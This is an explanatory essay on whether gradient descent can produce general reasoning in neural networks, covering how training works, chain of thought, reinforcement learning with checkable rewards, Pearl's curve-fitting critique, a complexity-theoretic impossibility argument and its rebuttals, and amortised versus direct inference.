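# Whether gradient descent can produce general reasoning

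## Gradient descent, neural networks and what general reasoning involves

Gradient descent is a method for finding a low point of a mathematical function by taking repeated small steps downhill. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed it in 1847. Engineers now use it to train neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other modern AI. They choose a measure of the network's error, and gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until that error is small.

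AI researchers have long disagreed about whether gradient descent can produce general reasoning. Sceptics argue that fitting a network's parameters to examples produces a very good pattern recogniser, but that drawing conclusions, following a rule or making a plan requires something more. Their opponents reply that these abilities reduce the network's error, so enough training of a suitable network will produce them.

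### How gradient descent trains a network

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by an adjustable weight, sums the results, adds an adjustable bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice of function keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* works through the usual teaching example, a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness values of 784 pixels, passes them through two layers of 16 units each, and ends in ten outputs, one per digit. Even this small network has 13,002 weights and biases (researchers often call both "weights").

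Nobody writes a description of what a 3 looks like. The programmer supplies tens of thousands of labelled images and a loss, which is a single number for how badly the network is doing. In the digit example the loss on one image is the sum of the squared differences between the ten outputs and the ten correct values, and the loss on the whole collection is the average. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise and the loss is high. Training then applies one rule over and over:

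new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased, so subtracting the gradient from the weights moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network with a single weight is small enough to train by hand. In this example, the network computes w × x, and the only training example is x = 2 with correct answer 6, so the ideal weight is 3. The loss is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 4 × (2w − 6). Training starts at w = 1 with a step size of 0.05.

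- First step: the network outputs 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. The new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.
- Second step: the network outputs 3.6, the loss is 5.76 and the gradient is −9.6. The new weight is 1.8 − 0.05 × (−9.6) = 2.28.

The output is now 4.56 and the loss about 2.07. Each further step removes 40% of the remaining error. This progress depends on the step size. With 0.3 instead of 0.05, the first step would go to w = 5.8, where the loss is about 31, and later steps would land even farther from the minimum.

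Large networks follow the same arithmetic with billions of weights. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates all the slopes in one backward sweep through the layers, and engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at a time. 3Blue1Brown points out that the valley in which the weights settle depends on the random starting point and may not be the deepest one. The loss measures performance only on the training examples, so engineers hold back some examples to test the finished network. Gradient descent also does not favour reasoning over memorising if both lower the loss equally.

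### Transformers and chain of thought

Language models use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It works on chunks of text called tokens, typically a word or part of a word. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these lists. Each layer has two parts. In the first, called attention, the model compares each position in the text with the positions before it and mixes in information from them, taking more from those that match better. In "Maria gave Tom the keys because he was driving", the position of "he" can draw heavily on "Tom". In the second part, a small ordinary network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next.

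A forward pass is one such run from input to output, with the weights unchanged. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and makes another forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so each next token gets the same number of processing stages, however hard it is to predict.

Chain of thought is a way around that limit. A model that has to give 17 × 24 at once must do all the work in the passes that produce the answer. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, those results are in the text, and later passes only have to add them. Isola (2024), in *Inference methods for deep learning*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, groups chain of thought with search methods, such as those in game-playing programs, that use extra computation on a particular question after training. Machine-learning engineers use "inference", as in the lecture's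 title, for any use of a trained model on new data. In the debate about reasoning, the word has its older and narrower meaning of working out a conclusion about a particular case from what one knows. A model can perform inference in the engineers' sense without reasoning in this way.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a large body of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If training raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 1.39 to about 0.69. During this stage the model predicts each token from the real text that precedes it, not from its own earlier guesses, a practice Isola lists under its usual name, teacher forcing.

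Developers then train the model further, on sample conversations and on people's judgements of its answers. The important later stage for reasoning is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of thought, two might reach the right answer. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each success therefore scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. The training program then changes the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to these scores.

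This second stage still changes the weights by gradient steps, but the model learns from its own attempts instead of from existing text. Pretraining minimises the prediction loss, while reinforcement learning minimises the negative of the expected reward, whose gradient the program estimates from the sampled attempts. Nobody has to supply the intermediate steps, so training can strengthen a line of reasoning that no human wrote down. But training can only reinforce a success that the model has already produced. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and that problem contributes nothing to the update.

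After all this the developers normally freeze the weights.

### What general reasoning involves

There is no agreed definition of reasoning to test such systems against. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of 24 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened on the future of the field, treats reasoning as deriving new information from given knowledge. The result is certain if the method is formally sound and only plausible otherwise. The panel also surveyed the association's community, and slightly over 55% of respondents took the questions on reasoning. Of these, 77.5% said that a process must be able to incorporate knowledge to count as reasoning, 72.5% that it must be able to provide explanations and 56.9% that it must involve several steps. Only 37.4% required guaranteed correctness. It seems right not to require this, since most human reasoning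 would fail that standard too.

"General" adds breadth. The abilities in dispute are roughly these:

- Inference beyond recognition. Seeing that a photograph shows a dog is recognition. Concluding that the dog must have come in at the back, because the front door was locked, combines facts into one that was not in the picture.
- Variables and rules. Anyone who grasps that a parent's parent is a grandparent can apply this to people with names they have never heard. To do so they must bind a variable, that is, hold a particular value in a role so that one rule works whatever the value is.
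- Many dependent steps. Each step uses the result of the last, so errors accumulate: a reasoner who gets each step right 99% of the time, and never goes back to check, completes a hundred steps without a slip only about 37% of the time.
- Unfamiliar problems, where no worked example of the same type is available to imitate.
- Fast and lasting learning. A person can pick up a card game in an evening and still know it next month. A language model can pick up a task from its prompt, but its weights do not change, and a fresh conversation starts without the lesson.
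- Planning in the physical world, which takes some internal model of what will happen if one pushes, pours or lets go.

A system can have some of these abilities without the others. It might carry out long proofs but be unable to load a dishwasher, so a single yes or no about "reasoning" would leave out most of what is interesting. A person doesn't need all of these abilities at full strength to count as a reasoner, either.

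### Three questions that are easy to confuse

For each ability, we can ask whether any setting of the weights would provide it (expressivity), whether training would find such a setting with realistic data and time (learnability), and whether the setting that training finds would still work beyond the training examples. A toy puzzle shows how the answers can differ.

In one task, a network receives the states of four on/off switches and must output 1 if the number that are on, s, is odd and 0 if it is even. Three units can compute s, s − 1 and s − 2, with negative values replaced by zero, and the output can be the first minus twice the second plus twice the third. This correctly gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, but for s = 4 it gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2 instead of 0. Adding a fourth unit that computes s − 3 in the same way, with an output weight of −2, corrects this, so a network of this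 design with four units can represent the rule exactly.

Suppose the training data contain every setting of the switches except the one with all four on. The three-unit network has zero loss on those fifteen examples. Adding the fourth unit does not help, because it outputs zero on all fifteen. The slope for its output weight is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the weight at whatever value it started with. The trained network fits all fifteen examples but can still get the sixteenth case wrong.

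Learnability can also fail when the network can represent the rule. If the puzzle is enlarged to 100 switches, of which only an unknown 50 count, the same construction, with 50 units, still represents the rule. But there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose the 50, and someone who knew 49 of them and watched only those would predict the answer no better than a coin toss. Partial progress therefore barely reduces the loss, and the gradient at a random starting point contains almost no information about which switches matter, so gradient descent has little to guide it towards the solution.

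People often confuse these questions when they argue about neural networks. A proof that transformers can represent an algorithm is no evidence that training finds it, and a model's failure on a long problem does not show that no transformer could solve it.

### How opinion has divided

The public debate has mostly been about scaling, which means using more data, more computation and larger networks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates disagreement over whether scaling will keep delivering gains from disagreement over whether those gains lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. Optimists point to the breadth of abilities that have appeared with scale. Critics say current systems lack basic capacities such as causal reasoning and a model of the world.

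In the AAAI survey of March 2025, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Fortune (2025) likened this result to the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling language models would not reach human-level AI, and contrasted it with the views of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who thought AGI was approaching. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel's list of weaknesses included long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world.

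The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% figure may be based on fewer than 475 people. In the section on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic instead of learned weights.

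The panel's survey is informative as history but is weak evidence about gradient descent. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reinforcement learning on checkable problems was new in language models and well before AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Its headline question was also about scaling, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a different network trained by gradient descent to succeed. LeCun, for example, proposed an alternative in 2022 that relies on a world model that gradient descent would train.

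The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, run from April 20 to May 11, 2026, that asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

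These figures can't be compared with the 76% to show a change of opinion, because the question was about when AGI would arrive by any method, and it excluded physical work. There is also some reason to suspect that the forecast dates are too late. The same panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

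## Two arguments that learning cannot produce thought in principle

Some sceptics think that training is the wrong kind of process to produce a thinker, however big the network or good the data. One argument for this view starts from what gradient descent does, and another from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires.

### The function-fitting argument

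In its barest form the first argument runs:

1. Gradient descent only fits a function to data.
2. Thinking is not function fitting.
3. Therefore a system that gradient descent produces does not think.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning about probability and causes, made the best-known published statement close to this. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that all the impressive achievements of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, amount to "just fitting a curve to data".

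Pearl had a more specific reason. He sorts questions into three levels: association (what seeing one thing indicates about another), intervention (what would happen if someone changed something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had gone differently). Data about associations cannot by themselves settle questions on the two higher levels. Suppose two lamps, A and B, are always either both on or both off, and are on half the time. A might control B, or B might control A. Both wirings produce the same records, so no curve fitted to those records can show which one is real, however well it fits. But if someone forces A on, B will light every time under the first wiring and only half the time under the second.

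The mathematics is right, but the limit comes from the records rather than from gradient descent, and a person who had only those records would be just as stuck. Text is richer data because it includes people's accounts of what happened when they forced a lamp on. Pearl came to accept something like this. When Amstat News (2023) asked whether AI was still only fitting functions to data, Pearl answered that the situation had changed because text contains causal information. Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a firing-squad puzzle in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. ChatGPT correctly explained that the prisoner would have died even without the first soldier's shot, because the second would still have fired.

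Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and predicted that it would need prompting from scratch if given a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure. This is a testable prediction about what one system had learned, whereas the 2018 remark was meant to hold for all curve fitting. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* disagreed with Pearl even about the need for built-in causal machinery, arguing that a learner could pick up causal reasoning from data that reflects decisions and their outcomes. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Michael Guerzhoy (2026) seems right to class Pearl's argument as one about learnability, since Pearl never argued that networks are unable to represent a causal model.

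Without the point about causes, the argument moves from a premise about what the training program does to a conclusion about what the trained network does. That step needs a further premise, that a thing can do only what the process that made it was doing. A glass lens is a counterexample, because it magnifies even though the grinding that made it does not.

A defender might object that the trained network is itself just a function from inputs to outputs. The same is true of a chess program that searches millions of positions before it moves. A function specifies which output goes with each input, but not how the system gets there. For example, a table of all the sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. The school method of carrying needs only 200 cases (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry), applied column by column, and it also works for longer numbers.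 On the original million sums, the table and the method are the same function. A good fit to those sums therefore does not show whether training has produced a table, a method or a mixture of the two.

### Evolution as a test case

The argument's form is invalid, because a parallel argument about evolution has premises about as good as the original's and a false conclusion. Natural selection only spreads genes that help their carriers leave descendants, and reasoning is not the same thing as leaving descendants. It would follow that the animals natural selection produced do not reason.

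In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman turns this comparison into a general view of how AI training relates to human learning. He argues that gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and that human learning corresponds to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Critics often contrast AI training with human learning because a network needs far more text than any person reads, it learns new skills slowly, and training it on one skill can damage another. Buckman replies that evolution is the better comparison, since it is also slow and forgetful and took billions of years to compress ancestral experience into DNA.

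Buckman adds that, under a few assumptions, evolution in the limit is gradient descent, because the expected change in a trait follows the slope of fitness. In a population where half the members have a trait value of 9 and half have 11, the mean is 10. If the first group leaves 0.9 offspring each and the second 1.1, fitness rises by 0.1 per unit of the trait. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, the next generation's mean is (9 × 0.9 + 11 × 1.1) ÷ 2 = 10.1. With a slope twice as steep (0.8 and 1.2 offspring), the mean would move to 10.2. The mean shifts in proportion to the gradient even though nobody calculates it. Backpropagation gets the same kind of update with far less computation.

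Buckman concedes that the comparison fits badly in two places. Large language models already have more parameters than human DNA could account for, and a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. Buckman suggests that developers may be putting more information into weights than DNA holds. One reader replied that the real core of such a model is probably much smaller and sparser than its parameter count implies.

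The concession about size may matter more than Buckman allows. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each is roughly 750 megabytes. A genome that small cannot list what to do in every situation an animal will meet, so selection strongly favoured brains that work things out after birth. A network with hundreds of billions of weights is under less pressure to work things out. It can lower its loss a long way by storing facts and stock responses, and the analogy does not guarantee that it will do anything else.

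Scott Alexander uses evolution to answer an argument related to the function-fitting one, that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor. His *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) distinguishes several levels at which one can describe a thinker. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction. Within a lifetime, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain organises itself by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Yet someone doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction or sensory input. Alexander argues that next-token prediction similarly describes what shaped the model and does not settle what the model does when it works on a problem.

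Alexander gives the example of Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. A separate internal direction for each possible count would take too many dimensions, and a single direction would be too coarse. Claude instead represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through about six dimensions, and compares it with the line's expected length by, in effect, rotating one curve against another. Training rewarded only correct predictions, but it produced a mechanism for measuring and comparing quantities. Breaking lines is far from general reasoning, and the example shows only that the training objective is a poor guide to the mechanism.

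Buckman and Alexander draw the analogy with evolution differently. Buckman compares evolution to gradient descent, while Alexander compares it to the AI companies that design the systems, and compares next-token training to what a brain does during a lifetime. If Buckman is right, a network's need for enormous amounts of data is no more of a problem than the time evolution took. But training is comparable to childhood if Alexander is right, and we still have to explain why a child needs much less data. Either version is enough to defeat the function-fitting argument. Alexander's does so even if predictive coding is wrong, because the point about reproduction doesn't depend on it.

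Neither version shows that gradient descent will produce reasoning. Evolution proves that a blind optimiser can produce it, but evolution also produced bacteria and oak trees, so success at an objective often does not involve thought. Evolution changed the learner's body plan, while gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose design engineers fixed in advance. What gradient descent finds depends on the network, the data and the objective.

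### The Ingenia theorem

The complexity argument is about what learning can find. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program with human-like behaviour could exist. But it denies that anyone could find one by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, the problem soon becomes impractical to solve as n increases. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

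To state their result, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, where each example pairs a situation s with something b that a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors. A situation is a string of up to n bits, and a behaviour is a string of fixed length. For each situation there is a set Bₛ of behaviours that a human might display, out of the set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future, but the program A that she ends up with must fit within a size limit K. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program for which

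Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do slightly better than that. The margin ε(n) can be tiny as long as it is "non-negligible", meaning that for large n it stays above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Ingenia also needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

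The Ingenia theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable even so. The proof is a reduction, a demonstration that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also solve another problem that is already known to be hard. The other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, has no particular connection with human behaviour. Someone receives samples that pair an n-bit string x with a single bit y, along with a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

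- some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time; or
- no program of size at most k predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The second bound is very close to a coin toss. With n = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, it exceeds one half by only 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues build on a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that telling the two cases apart is intractable, despite how different they are.

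Now suppose that a fast method M for AI-by-Learning existed. It would give a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string x as a "situation" and each bit y as the "behaviour", set K = k, and run M on the samples.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

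If a perfect predictor exists, M will eventually find a program with a non-negligible advantage, and the tests will detect it. For example, a program that is right 51% of the time can be distinguished from a coin flip after some tens of thousands of samples. If no program of the permitted size can beat chance, nothing M produces will beat it either. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

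The proof would apply equally to any way of learning from examples, not just gradient descent. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which seem human-like until someone tests them rigorously. They extend the conclusion to individual capacities, including reasoning, planning and language. They argue that building the capacities one at a time would not help, because an efficient way of making the parts and combining them would be an efficient way of making the whole.

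### Where the proof goes wrong

The weak point in the reduction is its use of D. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in step 1 of the reduction it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that these are different. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail completely on strings and bits from some contrived program. The procedure would then give wrong answers to Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

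According to Guerzhoy, the appendix to the original paper requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution". With that requirement the proof is valid, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn every function from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is much more regular than an arbitrary function. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to have the regular structure of natural images, so a learner can rule out most conceivable distributions before it sees any data.

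Guerzhoy also offers a reductio. The proof uses no facts about humans, so one could replace "human-like AI" throughout with "image recognition on ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that image classifiers make errors that people do not, and they do cite work on the failings of neural networks as models of human vision. That reply would not save the proof, because the proof only requires a system to do slightly better than chance.

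The same low standard is a problem for their explanation of why current AI looks so successful. They write that AI systems will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much the systems improve. But if there are 2ⁿ situations, a system that errs in one out of a million of them is also wrong in exponentially many. A system falls short of the theorem's standard only if it does no better than random guessing, and a random string of characters is almost never something a person would say. A language model easily meets that standard, even on prompts a page long, which is about 20,000 bits.

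The theorem concerns how the work grows as situations become more complex, so success at any one size cannot refute it. For the same reason, it sets no limit at the sizes that people actually deal with. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes this complaint more generally, saying that results in complexity theory describe the limiting behaviour of fully general solutions and have no practical bearing on AI. That is a little too sweeping, since the security of modern encryption depends on problems that are hard at practical sizes. But encryption relies on evidence that typical instances are hard, and nobody has supplied such evidence for learning human behaviour.

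Guerzhoy's objection rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The four-switch puzzle from the previous section is an example. Four switches have sixteen settings, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules that assign 0 or 1 to each setting. After a learner has seen the outputs for fifteen settings, two rules remain, and they disagree about the sixteenth. If every rule is equally likely, no learner can predict that output better than a coin toss. Learning works in practice because rules are not equally likely, and because some methods have an inductive bias suited to the rules that occur in the world. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, which helps because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a suitable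 bias for general intelligence, but a proof of impossibility would have to show that none exists.

A more promising way to try to repair the proof is to argue that people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, so their behaviour may include functions that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that it matters whether the data include the intermediate steps. If they do, the learner can study them, and the problem may become much easier. If they don't, the task may be one that no reasoner could manage. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that is hardly a defect of reasoning.

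Van Rooij and Guest returned to the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for psychologists. They treat the theorem as established and write that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI. In the main text, they do not address Guerzhoy's objection, which had by then appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Much of the article is about whether AI models explain human thought, which is a separate question. In its account of the article, Radboud University repeats a comparison with tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone knew what caused them. The comparison is a good argument against treating a predictive model as a theory of the mind, but it has no bearing on whether the model can reason.

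Evolution also poses a difficulty for intractability claims in general. Guerzhoy asks how the Earth produced organisms with human-level language if producing them is intractable. Four billion years is only about 10¹⁷ seconds, which is tiny compared with quantities that grow exponentially. One answer would be that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most complexity theorists doubt this, and intractability arguments normally assume the opposite. The other would be that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps with observers existing only on the rare planet where it did. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

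Defenders of the theorem could make a reply that Guerzhoy does not discuss. Evolution did not have to match behaviour specified in advance. It produced an intelligent species, and "human-like" is now defined by how that species behaves. Imitating a particular species from samples could be much harder than producing a reasoner of some kind. But this defence limits the theorem to imitation. A program solves AI-by-Learning only if it does what a human might do, so a sound argument that no human would think of would count as a failure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has a different target and source of information, since an automatic checker rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. Even a repaired proof about imitation would therefore leave open whether that kind of training can produce reasoning.

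## Learning features and drawing inferences

If no argument from principle rules out a trained reasoner, the next question is what training produces in practice. Many sceptics accept that gradient descent is very good at learning features but doubt only that it can learn to draw inferences.

A feature is a property of the input that a network has learned to detect and use. The network detects a property when it produces an internal pattern of numbers that varies with that property. It uses the property when its later parts depend on that pattern, so that changing the pattern changes the output much as changing the property would. An inference is a conclusion about a particular case that a reasoner works out from what it knows. In the earlier example of the photograph, recognising the dog requires a feature, while working out which door it came in by requires an inference.

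Detecting a feature and drawing an inference can produce the same output. "White can force checkmate" is a property of a chess position, so a network that correctly identifies the positions where it holds has, in one sense, only detected a feature. How the network arrived at the label determines whether it has also drawn an inference.

### Percepts and concepts

In 2017 the mathematician Sarah Constantin argued that larger versions of the networks of the time would not reach human-level intelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

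1. A percept is a cluster of data points that lie close together by some measure of distance, such as all the images whose pixels nearly match a certain stick figure.
2. A concept survives a change in how the data are represented. Someone with the concept of a man can apply it to images of 64 × 64 pixels and, tomorrow, to images of 128 × 128. A cluster of points with 4,096 coordinates does not determine which points with 16,384 coordinates belong with it.
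3. General claims need concepts. After meeting 999 mortal men, a statistician can predict that the next one will be mortal too. But "all men are mortal" covers everything that counts as a man, so reasoning with it requires a stable notion of what men are.
4. Nobody knew how to assign and update probabilities for such claims in a coherent and general way. Constantin regarded neural networks as simplified probabilistic models, so nobody knew how to do it with networks either.
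5. Training was unlikely to find concepts by itself. Image recognition had worked partly because people already understood a good deal about vision and built it into the networks. Constantin thought that getting intelligence "by accident" from a very large network was about as likely as getting a cure for cancer that way from a very large pile of biological data.

Constantin concluded that if human-level AI arrived within a century or so, some conceptual breakthrough would be responsible.

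The claims about what general reasoning needs hold up fairly well. Researchers did not know how to build concepts into a model, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that models can't learn them. Nobody could write down a definition of a cat that works on photographs either, and networks still learned to recognise cats. Constantin saw this gap in the argument and predicted that training would not find concepts its designers did not understand, but that prediction has held up poorly.

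Some of the best evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers approximated parts of the model with a substitute built from 30 million features, many of which people can interpret, and then tested their conclusions by intervening in the original model. In one experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active for all three prompts. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features and activated "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language.

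A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 was active in texts that have very little in common except the sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped to predict the minute at which an observation ended. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count up from 1959, just before the model had to predict the year 1995.

This is close to what Constantin meant by a concept, but the test was easier because Claude had seen all three languages in training, whereas Constantin imagined a format that arrives after training. A feature for "man" is also not a rule about all men, which would require variable binding. One could argue that the transformer, which appeared in the same year as Constantin's argument, was the missing breakthrough, but its designers did not build in a theory of concepts, and Constantin had counted earlier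 network designs, such as convolutional networks, as minor advances.

### Amortised and direct inference

Statisticians have a more precise way to separate recognising an answer from working one out. Let x be the case at hand, y a possible answer, and s(y; x) a score for how good that answer is. Direct inference looks for the best answer to this particular case:

y*(x) = the y that maximises s(y; x)

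Amortised inference applies a mapping that training has already fixed:

ŷ(x) = f(x)

The word comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it out. Training f takes a lot of computation, but each answer afterwards takes little. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example from a network that models handwritten digits. Finding good internal descriptions of 1,024 images by optimising from scratch took 8 seconds, while a trained network produced descriptions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. The programmer can train f either by supplying correct answers for it to match or by adjusting the weights to raise the average score of f(x), which doesn't require knowing the answers beforehand.

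Chess shows the difference between finding a move by instinct and finding it by search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the two sides started level on material, a program that searches two moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, finds that White has lost a knight, which players usually value at 3 points. It therefore scores the sacrifice at −3 and chooses a quiet move that scores 0. At a depth of three, it finds the checkmate and chooses the sacrifice. A player who relies on instinct feels that the knight belongs on g6 because similar sacrifices have worked before. More time generally improves a search, but consulting a mistaken instinct for longer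 does not correct it.

Beren Millidge, then working at the AI safety company Conjecture, used the distinction to compare kinds of AI. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortised one needs to see millions of games. With unlimited computing power, the search would find the best move, but the amortised program would only become a better model of its training data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. A perfect model of today's internet would write what people today imagine such a book would contain.

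That conclusion is too strong for reinforcement learning. As one reader of Millidge's essay pointed out, an agent in training can use extra computing power to gather more experience, so its data are not fixed. Millidge himself expected advanced AI to combine the two methods. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses a network to propose promising moves and a search to examine where they lead. People seem to do something similar, acting out of habit in familiar situations and planning in new ones when they have the energy.

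The amortisation gap is the quality that a system loses by using one shared mapping instead of working out each case separately. Suppose an answer y to case x scores −(y − x²)², so the best answer is always x², and the cases are 0, 1 and 2. Solving them separately gives 0, 1 and 4, each with a perfect score of zero. If the shared mapping f has to be a straight line, the best choice is f(x) = 2x − 1/3, which gives −1/3, 5/3 and 11/3. Its average score is −2/9, so the gap is 2/9. A semi-amortised method, as Amos calls it, would start from these answers and then use the score to improve them. One gradient step on each answer, with a step size of 0.25 and the weights of f unchanged, halves every error and reduces the gap to 1/18.

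A straight line is too simple for this problem, but a gap can also arise because the mapping lacks information. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, analyse models in which hidden states follow one another and each produces an observation. An example is guessing each day's weather from whether a colleague brought an umbrella. An umbrella in a week full of umbrellas is stronger evidence of rain than a lone one, so a mapping that receives only one day at a time cannot give the best answer in both cases. They prove that for some models of this type no mapping closes the gap unless it receives the entire sequence. For simpler models the gap disappears, and in one of their examples three learned numbers are enough to close it, however many observations there are.

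Amortised answers are not necessarily worse than direct ones. A transformer sees its whole prompt, so the umbrella problem cannot arise for anything in the prompt. However, it can do only a limited amount of computation in one forward pass.

### Tables, hidden search and written search

The distinction is clear for a chess engine and a moment's instinct, but some systems are harder to classify.

Chess programmers have computed the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in tables. A program that uses these tables plays such endings perfectly. Its inference is entirely amortised, with no gap, but it does no reasoning about the position during the game because all the work was done when the programmers filled in the tables. As with the table of sums in the previous section, correct answers alone do not show how a system gets them. But a table for the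 whole of chess would need more than 10⁴⁰ entries, so a network with a hundred million weights that plays well must be doing something other than looking up a stored result for each position.

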